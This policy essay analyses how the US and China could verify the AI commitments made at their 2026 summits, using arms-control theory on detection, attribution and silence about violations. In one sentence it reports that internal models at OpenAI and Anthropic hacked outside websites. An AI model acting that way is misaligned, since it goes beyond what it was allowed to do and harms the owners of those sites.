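# Verifying US–China agreements on AI when both governments gain from claiming success

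## What verification means and why governments may overstate compliance

In 2026 the United States and China made several new commitments to each other on artificial intelligence. In September they agreed to open a new official dialogue on AI (The Indian Express, *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*), and Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). In November the two leaders agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions made with AI. Neither government has published a method for checking whether the other keeps these commitments. Udinmwen (2026) pointed out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military pledge would work.

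Compliance means doing what an agreement requires. Verification is how one party gains confidence, though not necessarily proof, that another is complying, usually by being able to detect violations. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes verification as a way for the two countries to cooperate on AI risks with more confidence in each other, and says that arrangements acceptable to both still need research and testing.

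A state can verify some things alone, using its own satellites, sensors and signals intelligence, which are known as national technical means. *Technology and politics*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that American and Soviet negotiators put the phrase into a treaty in 1972 but never defined it. The Americans didn't want a list of methods because it would reveal secret ones, and any method left off might lose the treaty's protection against interference. Other methods of verification, such as inspections or data exchanges, need the other side's cooperation.

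Partial defection means keeping part of a commitment, or only its letter, while breaking the rest. SIPRI's chapter describes a spectrum of six kinds of conduct that governments call violations. At one end, a state deliberately builds a military capability that the agreement was supposed to rule out. At the other end, the accuser has misread poor information and there is no violation. In between are acts that offend the spirit of an agreement but break no clause, breaches by careless subordinates, permitted acts that make checking harder, and disputes over ambiguous wording. Most partial defection falls in this middle range, where the accused government can offer an innocent explanation. Partial defection can also begin after a violation is discovered. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) examines four long-running cases of violation. In three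 of them (Germany after 1919, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea), governments that had been caught complied in part to placate the other side.

Outsiders often have little information beyond readouts, which are a government's own published summaries of its meetings and may differ from the other side's. A claimed success is a government's public statement that an agreement is working, regardless of whether the evidence shows compliance.

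### From a violation to a cost

Three things must happen before cheating has public consequences. The other side must observe the forbidden activity. It must then attribute the activity to the cheating government rather than to a private firm or a criminal group. Finally, someone with authority must say so or act. Better sensors help mostly with observing the activity.

Let *G* be what a government gains by cheating and *P* the penalty it would suffer. Let *o* be the chance that the other side observes the cheating, *a* the chance that it attributes what it has observed, and *r* the chance that someone then speaks out or acts. Cheating does not pay if

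*G* < *o* × *a* × *r* × *P*

An example with invented numbers shows how much the later steps matter. Suppose the gain from cheating is 10, the penalty is 50 and the chance of observation is 60%. If observation always led to punishment, the expected penalty would be 0.6 × 50 = 30, and no sensible government would cheat. Now suppose that observed cheating has a 70% chance of being attributed, and that there is then a 30% chance that anyone speaks out. The chance of punishment falls to 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 12.6% and the expected penalty to 6.3, so a government would gain by cheating.

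Better surveillance alone does little to save this agreement. If the chance of observing a breach rises to 95% and the other numbers stay the same, the expected cost of cheating is 9.98, still just short of the gain. Raising the chance that someone speaks out from 30% to 48% would push the expected cost above the gain without any improvement in surveillance. A small, ambiguous breach can be even safer for the cheater. If it brings a gain of only 3, but the injured side would speak out about it only 5% of the time, the expected cost is about 1.

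The gain from evasion can also change. In the framework in *Deterrence of Arms Control Treaty Evasion by Suspect Site Inspections* (1989), inspections affect both the chance of detection and how much the evader gains. This is plausible because a programme that has to hide from inspectors will usually be slower and more expensive.

The model counts only public losses, but a government that says nothing may still retaliate in private, for example by withholding cooperation on another issue. In the example above, private retaliation with an expected loss of 4 would bring the total to 10.3 and make cheating a bad bet again, though nobody outside the two governments would know why. Public silence is therefore weak evidence either that no violation took place or that one went unpunished.

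### Why the injured side may stay silent

The strategist Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, wrote the classic treatment of the third step. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Iklé (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it also fears consequences that outweigh its gains. He brought the argument to a wider audience in a January 1961 *Foreign Affairs* article, "After Detection—What?", which Roberts (2001) quotes and summarises at length in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question*. In Iklé's account, a would-be violator asks whether it can discourage, get around or absorb the other side's reaction. If it can, even a very high chance of detection will not stop it.

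Iklé was pessimistic about most of the possible reactions to a violation. He expected economic and political sanctions to worry cautious violators more than adventurous ones. He also thought sanctions would be hard to sustain, because the injured country might value its long-term policies more than punishing a violation that had already happened. He thought world opinion would be of little use because the public would soon forget the violation.

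That left military measures, which he divided into two types. "Restorative" measures bring back the military situation that existed before the agreement. But they leave the violator no worse off than if it had never cheated, or as Iklé put it, "heads you lose, tails we're even". In the formula above, a penalty that only cancels the gain makes *P* equal to *G*, so no probability below 100% can make the right-hand side larger than the left. "Punitive" measures go further and so deter better, but the injured country has to spend more on defence and risk a sharper military competition. Iklé called this a double sacrifice, and the measures deter a potential cheater only if it believes that its rival is willing to make it.

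Politicians have more personal reasons for not announcing violations. In 1983 Malcolm Wallop, a Republican senator and an opponent of the arms treaties of the 1970s, reworked Iklé's argument in an article now in the Ronald Reagan Presidential Library's *Soviet Arms Control Compliance and US Policy* (1983). Wallop wrote that leaders who have staked their reputations on an agreement fear the damage if the public comes to see it as a failure. A leader who announces a violation also has to propose a new policy in response, which will look more expensive and more frightening than carrying on. While talks continue, it is never a good time to accuse the other side, because it might walk out. Each ally also treats the others' hesitation as a reason to hesitate. Wallop repeated Iklé's example of the British prime minister Stanley Baldwin, who admitted that fear of losing an election had kept him from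 acknowledging German violations of the Treaty of Versailles.

Wallop was arguing for a position, as is the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a hawkish American institute that accuses Washington of overlooking opponents' non-compliance to protect the negotiating process. But one need not share their politics to see why a government might overlook violations. An agreement often brings benefits unrelated to its subject, such as calmer markets or progress on trade, and accusing the other side of non-compliance puts those at risk too.

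A government can also lose intelligence sources by speaking out about suspected cheating. When American officials complained in the early 1980s that the Soviet Union was encrypting data from its missile tests, Soviet officials reportedly asked which data the Americans needed and which they thought were missing. According to SIPRI, a full answer would have revealed what the Americans could and could not intercept, and they were reluctant to give one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) describes this sort of problem as a "disclosure dilemma", in which a state that reveals its evidence of cheating may become less able to detect cheating in future or may weaken other states' reasons to comply.

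The historical record gives Iklé some support. In none of the four cases that Koch and colleagues examined did the prospect of detection prevent the violation. By 1927, Britain and France had grown tired of enforcing the Versailles limits on Germany. The Soviet Union went ahead with a large radar that a treaty forbade, even though detection was likely, because it wrongly expected a response it could tolerate. The United States kept complaining for more than six years, and the Soviet government agreed to tear the radar down. This was the only dispute of the four to end both peacefully and in compliance, and the only purely bilateral one, which is mildly encouraging for an agreement between Washington and Beijing. But all four cases involved cheating, so they cannot show how often the fear of detection works. Koch and colleagues acknowledge this objection and reply that agreements nobody ever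 violated are rare.

### Why others allege too much

Some people gain from finding violations. Even without strong evidence, domestic opponents of an agreement can use an allegation to discredit the leaders who signed it, and a rival government can use one as leverage or as an excuse to escape limits it has come to dislike.

According to SIPRI, the American press received leaks about Soviet cheating almost daily in the early 1980s. One official dismissed a plan for posts to monitor troop movements in Central Europe because, he said, the Soviet Union could fly in soldiers dressed as civilians on civilian airliners. He did not say how many tens of thousands of disguised soldiers it would take to make a military difference.

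Weak allegations do lasting damage to the accuser's credibility. Roberts writes that the Reagan administration failed to convince allies that Soviet forces and their proxies were using chemical and biological weapons, and that the Clinton administration apparently failed to persuade critics that a pharmaceutical plant it had bombed in Sudan was involved in weapons work. By 2001, in his judgment, many friends and allies of the United States considered American evidence of non-compliance chronically unreliable. He notes that arguing about the evidence is also more convenient than acting on it.

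With incentives on both sides, statements about compliance are weaker evidence than they seem. As another illustration, suppose an observer thinks the other side is equally likely to be complying or partially defecting. Suppose also that the government would announce success 90% of the time if the other side were complying, and 80% of the time if it were not. After the announcement, the observer's estimate of the chance of compliance should rise from 50% to about 53%. An accusation from a politician who would have made it anyway is similarly weak evidence. Statements that hurt the speaker, such as a government's admission that its flagship agreement is failing, are stronger evidence.

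### Why arms control is rare

The discussion so far has taken the chance of observing a violation as given. Coe and Vaynman ask why rivals do not agree to raise it. Arming is expensive (military spending took about 2.2% of the world's output in 2016), and two rivals could in principle negotiate the same outcome that arming would bring and save the money. Coe and Vaynman think the fear of secret cheating only partly explains why rivals rarely do this, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let the other side inspect.

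In the model, two states, A and B, bargain over their disputes. In each round A either takes a costly action, such as an attack or an arms build-up of its own, or offers B a settlement. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept the offer. If it accepts, it can secretly pay a cost *k* to try to arm, and the attempt succeeds with probability *λ*. A detects an attempt with probability *τ*, which is higher when B is open to monitoring. A successful attempt becomes known at once.

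Consider first a deal in which A relies on its own intelligence alone. Such a deal can hold if

*δ*[*λ* + *τ*(1 − *λ*)]*S* ≥ *δλ*(*W* − *V*) − *k*

Here *δ* is a number below 1 that discounts the future. *S* is the surplus the two sides create by avoiding arming and conflict, which is also the most A can offer B as a reward for complying. *W* is what B could expect from a conflict once newly armed, and *V* is what B gets after the deal collapses and punishment begins. The left side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, either because it arms and A learns of it, or because it tries to arm and fails but A detects the attempt. The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected benefit of arming minus its cost. The greater the temptation, the better A's monitoring has to be. Coe and Vaynman call the minimum level of monitoring needed the transparency requirement.

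If A's own intelligence is inadequate, B can admit inspectors. The paper finds that if inspectors learned only whether B was arming, a deal would always be possible, however strong B's temptation to cheat and even if monitoring were imperfect. Distrust and the fear of cheating therefore cannot by themselves explain why arms control is rare.

Real inspectors learn other things, though. Someone who checks a base for banned missiles also sees how to attack the base. As B opens up, A's prospects in a conflict improve, and at some point A would do better to exploit what it has learned than to keep its side of the bargain. This gives a second condition:

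1 + *δC*(*τ*) − *k* + *δ*[*λW* + (1 − *λ*)*V*] ≤ 1/(1 − *δ*)

*C*(*τ*) is what A could expect from a conflict while B is open to monitoring at level *τ*. The remaining terms on the left are what B could get by accepting the current offer, shutting out the monitors and arming. The right side is everything the two sides have to share if peace lasts. If their alternatives add up to more than that, no settlement can satisfy both. The condition therefore sets a maximum level of monitoring, the security requirement.

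The transparency–security trade-off arises because access that proves compliance can also reveal secrets or weaknesses to a rival. Suppose A needs enough access to have at least a 60% chance of detecting an attempt to cheat. If B can allow enough access for an 80% chance without endangering its security, a deal is possible. If B can safely allow only enough for a 40% chance, no deal is possible, even though both sides would be better off with one.

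Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but never managed to limit armies or air forces. Warships took years to build, mostly in the open, so spies were enough to check on them. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian to military work, so limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors. Britain would not accept inspections because its stocks of war material had run dangerously low. Inspections would have exposed what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard" to France, which relied on a British guarantee against Germany. During the Cold War, most agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

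In Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed access to Saddam Hussein's palaces and to his Special Security Office. The office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam's life, at a time when the United States was supporting attempts to overthrow him. Iraq obstructed access to both the palaces and the office. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of guilt, and in 2002 their intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that Iraq was still pursuing banned weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996, and the mistaken conclusion contributed to a war.

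The strategist Colin Gray, whom Koch and colleagues quote with approval, explained the rarity of arms control differently. He held that only states with no need of arms control can achieve it, because the rivalry that makes it desirable also makes it impossible. If so, better monitoring is mostly wasted effort, whereas Coe and Vaynman's account makes it the priority, provided that it reveals less about everything else. The historical cases they describe support their account at least where the same rivals limited one weapon and not another, since general hostility would have ruled out limits on both. Older research attributes the rarity to domestic politics, but Coe and Vaynman answer that hawks at home are hard to satisfy mainly because the monitoring that would satisfy them is unsafe for the other side.

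The weaker point in their model, to my mind's-eye reading of Iklé, is what happens after detection.

Coe and Vaynman assume that A punishes any cheating it detects. If A will act on only some of the cheating it detects, *τ* shrinks towards the product of the three probabilities in the earlier formula, and B has to accept more intrusive monitoring to compensate. A reputation for staying silent therefore makes the next agreement harder to reach, because it raises the required transparency towards the most that the other side can safely allow.

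Coe and Vaynman see several ways to ease the trade-off. A neutral third party could inspect and report only whether a state is complying, if both sides trusted it and neither could infiltrate it. Better sensors can make inspections unnecessary. Negotiators can also exclude the most sensitive places, as they did in the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, which provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants but not of military bases. That may have been the only deal available, but it meant that nobody could honestly vouch for what happened at the bases. Any workable agreement will probably have similar gaps, which a claim of full compliance hides.

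AI's civilian and military uses are closely mixed, which makes it hard to verify compliance without exposing secrets. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how such a mix affects the prospects for limiting a technology. A 2026 article in the magazine War on the Rocks applies the argument to a possible US–China agreement on AI computing. Access to a data centre could show one side that the other is complying, but it could also reveal how a leading laboratory works and which sites serve national security. If the two governments restrict access to protect those secrets, some uncertainty about compliance remains, and opponents at home can use it to demand more intrusive checks.

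## The 2026 summits and what fragile talks left out

No AI commitment that Washington and Beijing announced in 2026 is known to give either government access to the other's laboratories or data centres, so the trade-off between transparency and security has not yet come up in practice. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times between May and November. After each meeting, the two governments gave separate accounts of the AI results, and these never fully matched.

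### Beijing in May

Relations on AI were poor before the first meeting. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal the most advanced AI from American companies. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists this among several frictions. Even so, both sides hinted at talks. An AI governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai noted a Reuters report that Trump's diplomats wanted a formal way to communicate about AI. Asked about this, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said only that the two sides were in touch about the visit. The Fudan centre took the answer as a sign that AI was a key item, though such a noncommittal reply is weak evidence.

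The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the Beijing summit does not mention AI. It covers 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and two new bodies, a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. Beijing announced the AI talks on 19 May, when foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the presidents had agreed to hold a dialogue between the two governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

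Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had already described a narrower purpose for the plan. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes him as saying the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices for keeping AI models away from non-state actors. Guo spoke of developing and governing AI for the good of human civilisation, so from the start the two governments described the purpose of the talks differently.

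Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* treats the lack of a parallel American announcement as an early sign that the two governments were not equally prepared. But the White House wrote its fact sheet to advertise trade deals to workers and farmers, and may have left out the agreement to talk about AI simply because it would not have helped much with that.

### Washington in September

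The first session of the dialogue was held just before Xi's state visit. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) placed it within that month's trade consultations. Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led it, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* from the Taiwanese news site UDN. Both men also run the trade negotiations, so the AI talks had the same leaders and timetable as the tariff talks from the beginning.

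The two written accounts released after the summit nearly agreed. The White House said the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, would hold the next exchange "by November 2026", and would set up a communication channel for incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the passage. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported the same dialogue and channel, with the next round "in November".

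The White House also said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of AI, because Trump thinks "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. Trump said in November that Xi liked the term too. The item from Xinhua, China's state news agency, uses only "artificial intelligence". The matter is trivial, but it is one of the few claims from the summit that anyone can check by reading.

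The two leaders had also set different expectations. Before the summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same way. At the White House, Xi called for the two countries to manage the technology and keep it under human control. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reported both remarks.

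The September text left most of the content for later. Chinese negotiators told Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV, that time had been very short and that the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November (*中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*). The account listed three possible topics: how to classify and grade AI risks, how to report incidents, and how to bring in other countries. On grading, it asked what counts as a major risk, so the two governments had set up a dialogue on AI risks without agreeing which ones were serious.

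China also wanted the talks to cover more than the September wording did. In October, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors that the two countries should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards" as well as guard against risks, according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026).

### Shenzhen in November

Bessent described the American aims on 10 November in a New York speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and hoped to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. He also warned against illusions about their differences.

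Six days later, on 16 November, the US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls. Chinese firms had been getting around export limits by renting advanced American AI chips in other countries' data centres. The new rule requires licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that the rule took effect on 19 November, the day the presidents met. Also on 16 November, reporters asked the Chinese foreign ministry about an AI declaration that the United States had signed with nine other countries. The spokeswoman Mao Ning replied that AI belongs to all humanity and that nobody should draw ideological lines or form closed circles around it, according to Jiemian's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理，不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026).

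China published an account of the meeting the same day. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, as reported in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The White House had still not released its own account when CNA published its analysis.

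Trump told reporters on 20 November that the technology might be "too super" and that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would hold back American innovation. Nobody announced what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. The day before, Trump had told the other leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, though he also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate safety rules. The Chinese account, as Global Times reported it, does not include the word "guardrails". Xi's words about guarding against safety risks might refer to the same conversation, or they might be standard language he uses at every summit.

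On 20 November, Bessent also announced the leaders' understanding on military AI, but it appears in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

UDN reported that both sides had confirmed 27 November as the date of the next SI Dialogue session. In a Caixin opinion article published on 24 November, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri still described the session as upcoming and suggested that the governments next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the session took place as planned or what it produced. Trump and Xi expected to meet for a fourth time in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

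### Who gained from announcing progress

Trump's party lost control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November. James Chen, a professor of diplomacy at Tamkang University in Taipei, told CNA that Trump "desperately needed a win" and that Xi gave him a stage. Trump called the trip a resounding success. Guardrails were also timely at home, where a run of technology outages had just led him to replace the White House's cyber director. They were easy to announce because there was no text for Congress or anyone else to examine. Bessent presented the military understanding as one of the trip's major achievements, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

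Xi's interest was in chips. "China needs to stop this spiral of additional export controls," the economist Alicia Garcia Herrero said in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that Beijing sees Trump as a check on hardliners in Washington. If so, it makes sense for Xi to help Trump look successful, whether or not the AI talks achieve anything.

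Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that former American officials argued the talks also give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Beijing presumably learns something too. A government that values the talks for information has a reason to continue them even if it suspects the other side of breaking its promises.

Analysts mostly agreed that the summits produced few concrete results. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, found few major new deals at the May summit. NPR's report on the Shenzhen meeting, which KJZZ carried, found more agreement to keep talking than actual change. Zhu Feng, an international relations scholar at Nanjing University, called that meeting the friendliest of the year but told Bloomberg that it would not change America's choice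 to compete with China.

Others thought the new working groups were worth having anyway. An Associated Press report after the September summit, carried by ABC News as *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), quoted Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing. Wang said that working-level contacts and crisis-management mechanisms suggested an effort to make stability last beyond the two leaders' personal diplomacy. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University told Global Times that working teams should now put the leaders' understandings into practice. Both men are judging the talks by what may come of them. There isn't much disagreement about the results so far, which are what Zhu and the American critics are judging.

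### How fragility shapes the terms

The AI talks depend on a trade truce that could collapse. In September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. China responded in October with broad controls on rare earths, which American manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Later that month both governments suspended these measures under a truce that now runs until 10 January 2027. Because the same officials handle AI and trade, either side can retaliate over AI by restricting minerals or raising tariffs.

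This affects the wording first. "Exchange views on risks and benefits" commits nobody to a view, so Trump can promise guardrails to one audience and oppose global regulation in front of another, and Xi can tell his own public that the two countries will keep AI under human control. A precise text would force one of them to disappoint somebody. But nobody can show that an undefined promise has been broken. Better satellites or spies would not help, because an observer has to know what counts as a violation before looking for one.

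The lack of inspection stems from a specific disagreement over access to AI systems, not just general mistrust. According to the Asia Society paper, Chinese researchers have argued that a meaningful safety assessment needs access to the system, and people in Washington can easily hear this as pressure to hand over sensitive technology. In April, the American company Anthropic announced that its model Mythos had found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. Its chief executive refused a Chinese think tank's request for access to the model. MacCarthy and Schonander quote the analyst Paul Triolo, who calls such access "politically radioactive" in the United States, even for defensive purposes. If Chinese institutions cannot use a finished model, Chinese inspectors are unlikely to get into the laboratory that trained it.

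Both sides also leave out the subjects they care about most. Chips were among the most closely watched issues before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, but they came up in neither Trump's opening remarks nor the Chinese readout. Leaving them out probably helps the talks survive, but it also means neither government can trade a concession on chips for a promise about AI that the other would rather not make.

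Finally, the US was reluctant to accuse China. When reporters asked Trump on 16 November about disputes in his administration over how hard to press Beijing, he answered, "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there." American media reported that he had put off tougher chip limits.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that accusing the other side of a breach is worth 2 to a government, that the truce is worth 50, and that an accusation has a 10% chance of wrecking a truce that would otherwise survive. If the truce is otherwise certain to survive, the expected loss from an accusation is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so the government keeps quiet. If the truce has only a 30% chance of lasting anyway, the expected loss falls to 0.1 × 0.3 × 50 = 1.5, and the accusation becomes worth making. Complaints about compliance could therefore multiply as 10 January approaches even if nobody's behaviour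 has changed.

American officials have spoken out at other times, though. In July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released its Kimi K3 model, the White House publicly accused Chinese firms of "adversarial distillation", which means using the outputs of a rival's model, against the rival's wishes, to train a model that copies its abilities. In September, as Xi's visit approached, the US government issued a cybersecurity warning on the same subject. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank in Washington, mentions both episodes in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

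The accusation is only a weak exception, because no known AI commitment from the 2026 summits forbids copying models. The White House could therefore complain without admitting that one of its own agreements was failing. The administration also did little afterwards. It reportedly considered acting against Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, but American technology companies objected, and it had taken no such step by the time of the think tank's report. This resembles the problem Fred Iklé described, in which an offence is detected but not punished.

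Beijing has come closer to alleging a breach. Guo said on 17 November that American chip controls "ran counter to" the two countries' common understandings, according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump's chip remarks*. He cites no particular clause in the report, so an outsider cannot tell whether the United States broke a promise, violated the spirit of one, or did neither. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, but Chen judged that Beijing would rather keep a low profile and wait.

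Divisions inside Washington add to the uncertainty. Bessent leads the AI dialogue for the United States, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that his department and the National Security Council directed and wrote the chip rule of 16 November. In the days before the summit, he publicly criticised the Commerce Department for moving too slowly on chips. Guo Shan, an economist at the consultancy Hutong Research, told CNA that the Chinese "don't really know who they can talk to". She thought talks on AI safety had probably become less likely since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects more tit-for-tat once the new Congress meets in January, partly because Democrats want stricter enforcement of chip controls.

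### Modest or ambitious talks

MacCarthy and Schonander, writing for the Brookings Institution in July, gave the fullest case for keeping the talks narrow. They want technical experts from both governments to meet regularly and share what they know about a short list of risks: cyberattacks, help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. They would leave out export controls, limits on open-source models and Chinese access to American models. The two sides would not trade concessions. They borrow the word "parallel" from Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment to mean that each country would adopt a safety measure because it thought the measure wise, whatever the other did.

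This approach avoids the verification problem because a government that promises only what it would do anyway gains nothing by cheating. But such talks can't get either country to accept a limit it dislikes. They also leave one way to defect, because a delegation can present outdated or incomplete test methods as its best.

MacCarthy and Schonander discuss two analysts who wanted more. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, hoped for agreements that would place some constraints on China's AI development and modest ones on America's. Triolo proposed a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines on issues such as cyber operations and model theft. MacCarthy and Schonander reply that red lines may come eventually, after confidence-building.

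The Center for American Progress thought the danger too urgent for that. Shortly before the September session, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that internal models had hacked outside websites, it called for the two governments to start discussing how to "pace the frontier", or slow the most advanced AI development so that safety work can keep up. It argued that the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power and that an uncontrolled American model could cause chaos in China, so Beijing should want to know how Washington plans to prevent that.

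Both governments might want a slowdown for that reason, but each would still need a way to know that the other had slowed down. Bessent objected on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The think tank noted that his reasoning would change if China did cooperate, but that would require him to be able to tell that China was cooperating.

The think tank proposed five results for September, and the governments delivered the easiest, an emergency line for AI. They also set a date for more talks, though neither account of the summit lists pacing as a topic. The published accounts contain no definition of a "genuine security threat" and no declaration that safety research should be public. The two governments issued separate statements instead of a joint one on losing control of AI.

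The proposal on research deserves more attention than it got. The think tank argued that America might benefit from publishing its work on controlling AI even if China did not do the same, because safer Chinese models are good for everyone. An agreement that benefits one side even when the other breaks it needs no verification, but there are probably few agreements like that.

Shortly before the September talks, a CCTV post that observers widely took as a signal of China's position set out two demands of its own. Washington should separate genuine security threats from mere technological competition, and it should first show that any rules bind American companies, for instance through outside audits. The Center for American Progress concluded that the United States had already mostly met the second demand. That seems generous, because the Center's main example of compulsory audits is a law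 in one state, Illinois, that doesn't require them until 2028, and the federal government was keeping its own framework for reviewing new models secret.

The Asia Society paper doubts that either plan would get far with existing institutions, and describes an "expertise-authority gap" in both countries. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation knows most about testing advanced models, but it cannot license them or stop a release. The White House pushed out the center's new head after four days in April, and in June officials reportedly told it to stop publishing evaluations temporarily. China divides responsibility among its internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the army. Its nearest equivalent to the American center is a network of universities and institutes, some of which test models, though the network itself does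 not. Trade officials lead the talks on both sides.

The gap matters for compliance as well as diplomacy. A government without an institution that can judge whether a model is dangerous cannot tell whether a rival has kept a promise about dangerous models, and may not even know whether its own companies have kept one.

### Do small steps lead to larger ones?

Supporters of modest talks usually assume that small steps will lead to larger ones. MacCarthy and Schonander expect red lines to become possible once regular exchanges have restored some trust. Yuyuan Tantian offered a more concrete mechanism, arguing that incident reports are needed to build a record of cases, and that nobody can work out how the risks develop or how to control them without that record.

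The two countries have tried this once before. American and Chinese officials held a first AI dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. By MacCarthy and Schonander's own account, each government already favoured that restraint for its own reasons, and the two negotiated only the timing and setting of the announcement, so the small step in Geneva may not have led to the larger one in November. The Geneva channel then lapsed when the American administration changed.

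People who studied the failure disagree about its cause. MacCarthy and Schonander say that the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the discussion drifted into trade and politics. The Asia Society paper says that generalists from diplomatic and White House channels ran the talks, with no technical institution supporting them. The two accounts differ even on whether the American delegates were technical experts or generalists. Matching the delegations better would address the problem MacCarthy and Schonander describe, but it would change little if the Asia Society paper is right, because both governments would first have to build new agencies.

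The 2026 talks have moved faster. The presidents agreed to a dialogue in May, their officials held a session and agreed to a channel in September, and Trump was promising joint guardrails by November. Each summit brought bigger announcements but hardly any new obligations. The announcements described no conduct that the other side could watch for, apart from the date of the next meeting.

The order of events also does not prove that the early steps caused the later ones. MacCarthy and Schonander call Anthropic's announcement about Mythos the turning point for restarting talks, and the hacking incidents disclosed in July added to the alarm. Shocks like these could have produced all the 2026 announcements without any trust building up. One abandoned channel and one that is a few months old are too little evidence to settle the question.

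Progress might be an agreed definition of a major risk, or a named agency on each side with the authority to act on such a risk, rather than another warm announcement. It would also have to outlast the current leaders. Trump has two years left in office, and according to CNA he told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem while the two of them were running things.

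## Promises to keep humans in control of weapons

In Lima in November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. That promise has outlasted Biden's presidency, and Chinese state television still cited it in October 2026 (CCTV News, *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, 2026). The promise on military AI that Trump and Xi reportedly made in Shenzhen covers far more weapons, but much less about it is in writing.

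### What each government put on record

In 2024 the US and Chinese governments published the main point in almost the same words. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) states that both presidents affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Xinhua's English version, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), uses the phrase "human control, instead of AI, over the decision to use nuclear weapons".

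The American readout adds that both leaders stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Han Mo and Yang Yijun's long Chinese-language account for Xinhua includes the nuclear clause but leaves this sentence out. Beijing doesn't seem to object to it, though, because the 2026 CCTV report attributes the same wording to both presidents.

The American wording for 2026 comes from Bessent's CNBC interview on 20 November, in which he gave three versions of the promise, all quoted in *Bessent* (Frudd, 2026). He first said that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", then that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version covers every military decision that AI makes, while the other two cover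 only major actions or operations. "SI" here means AI in general, not just some future, more powerful technology, because Trump had ordered the government in September to use the term in place of "AI".

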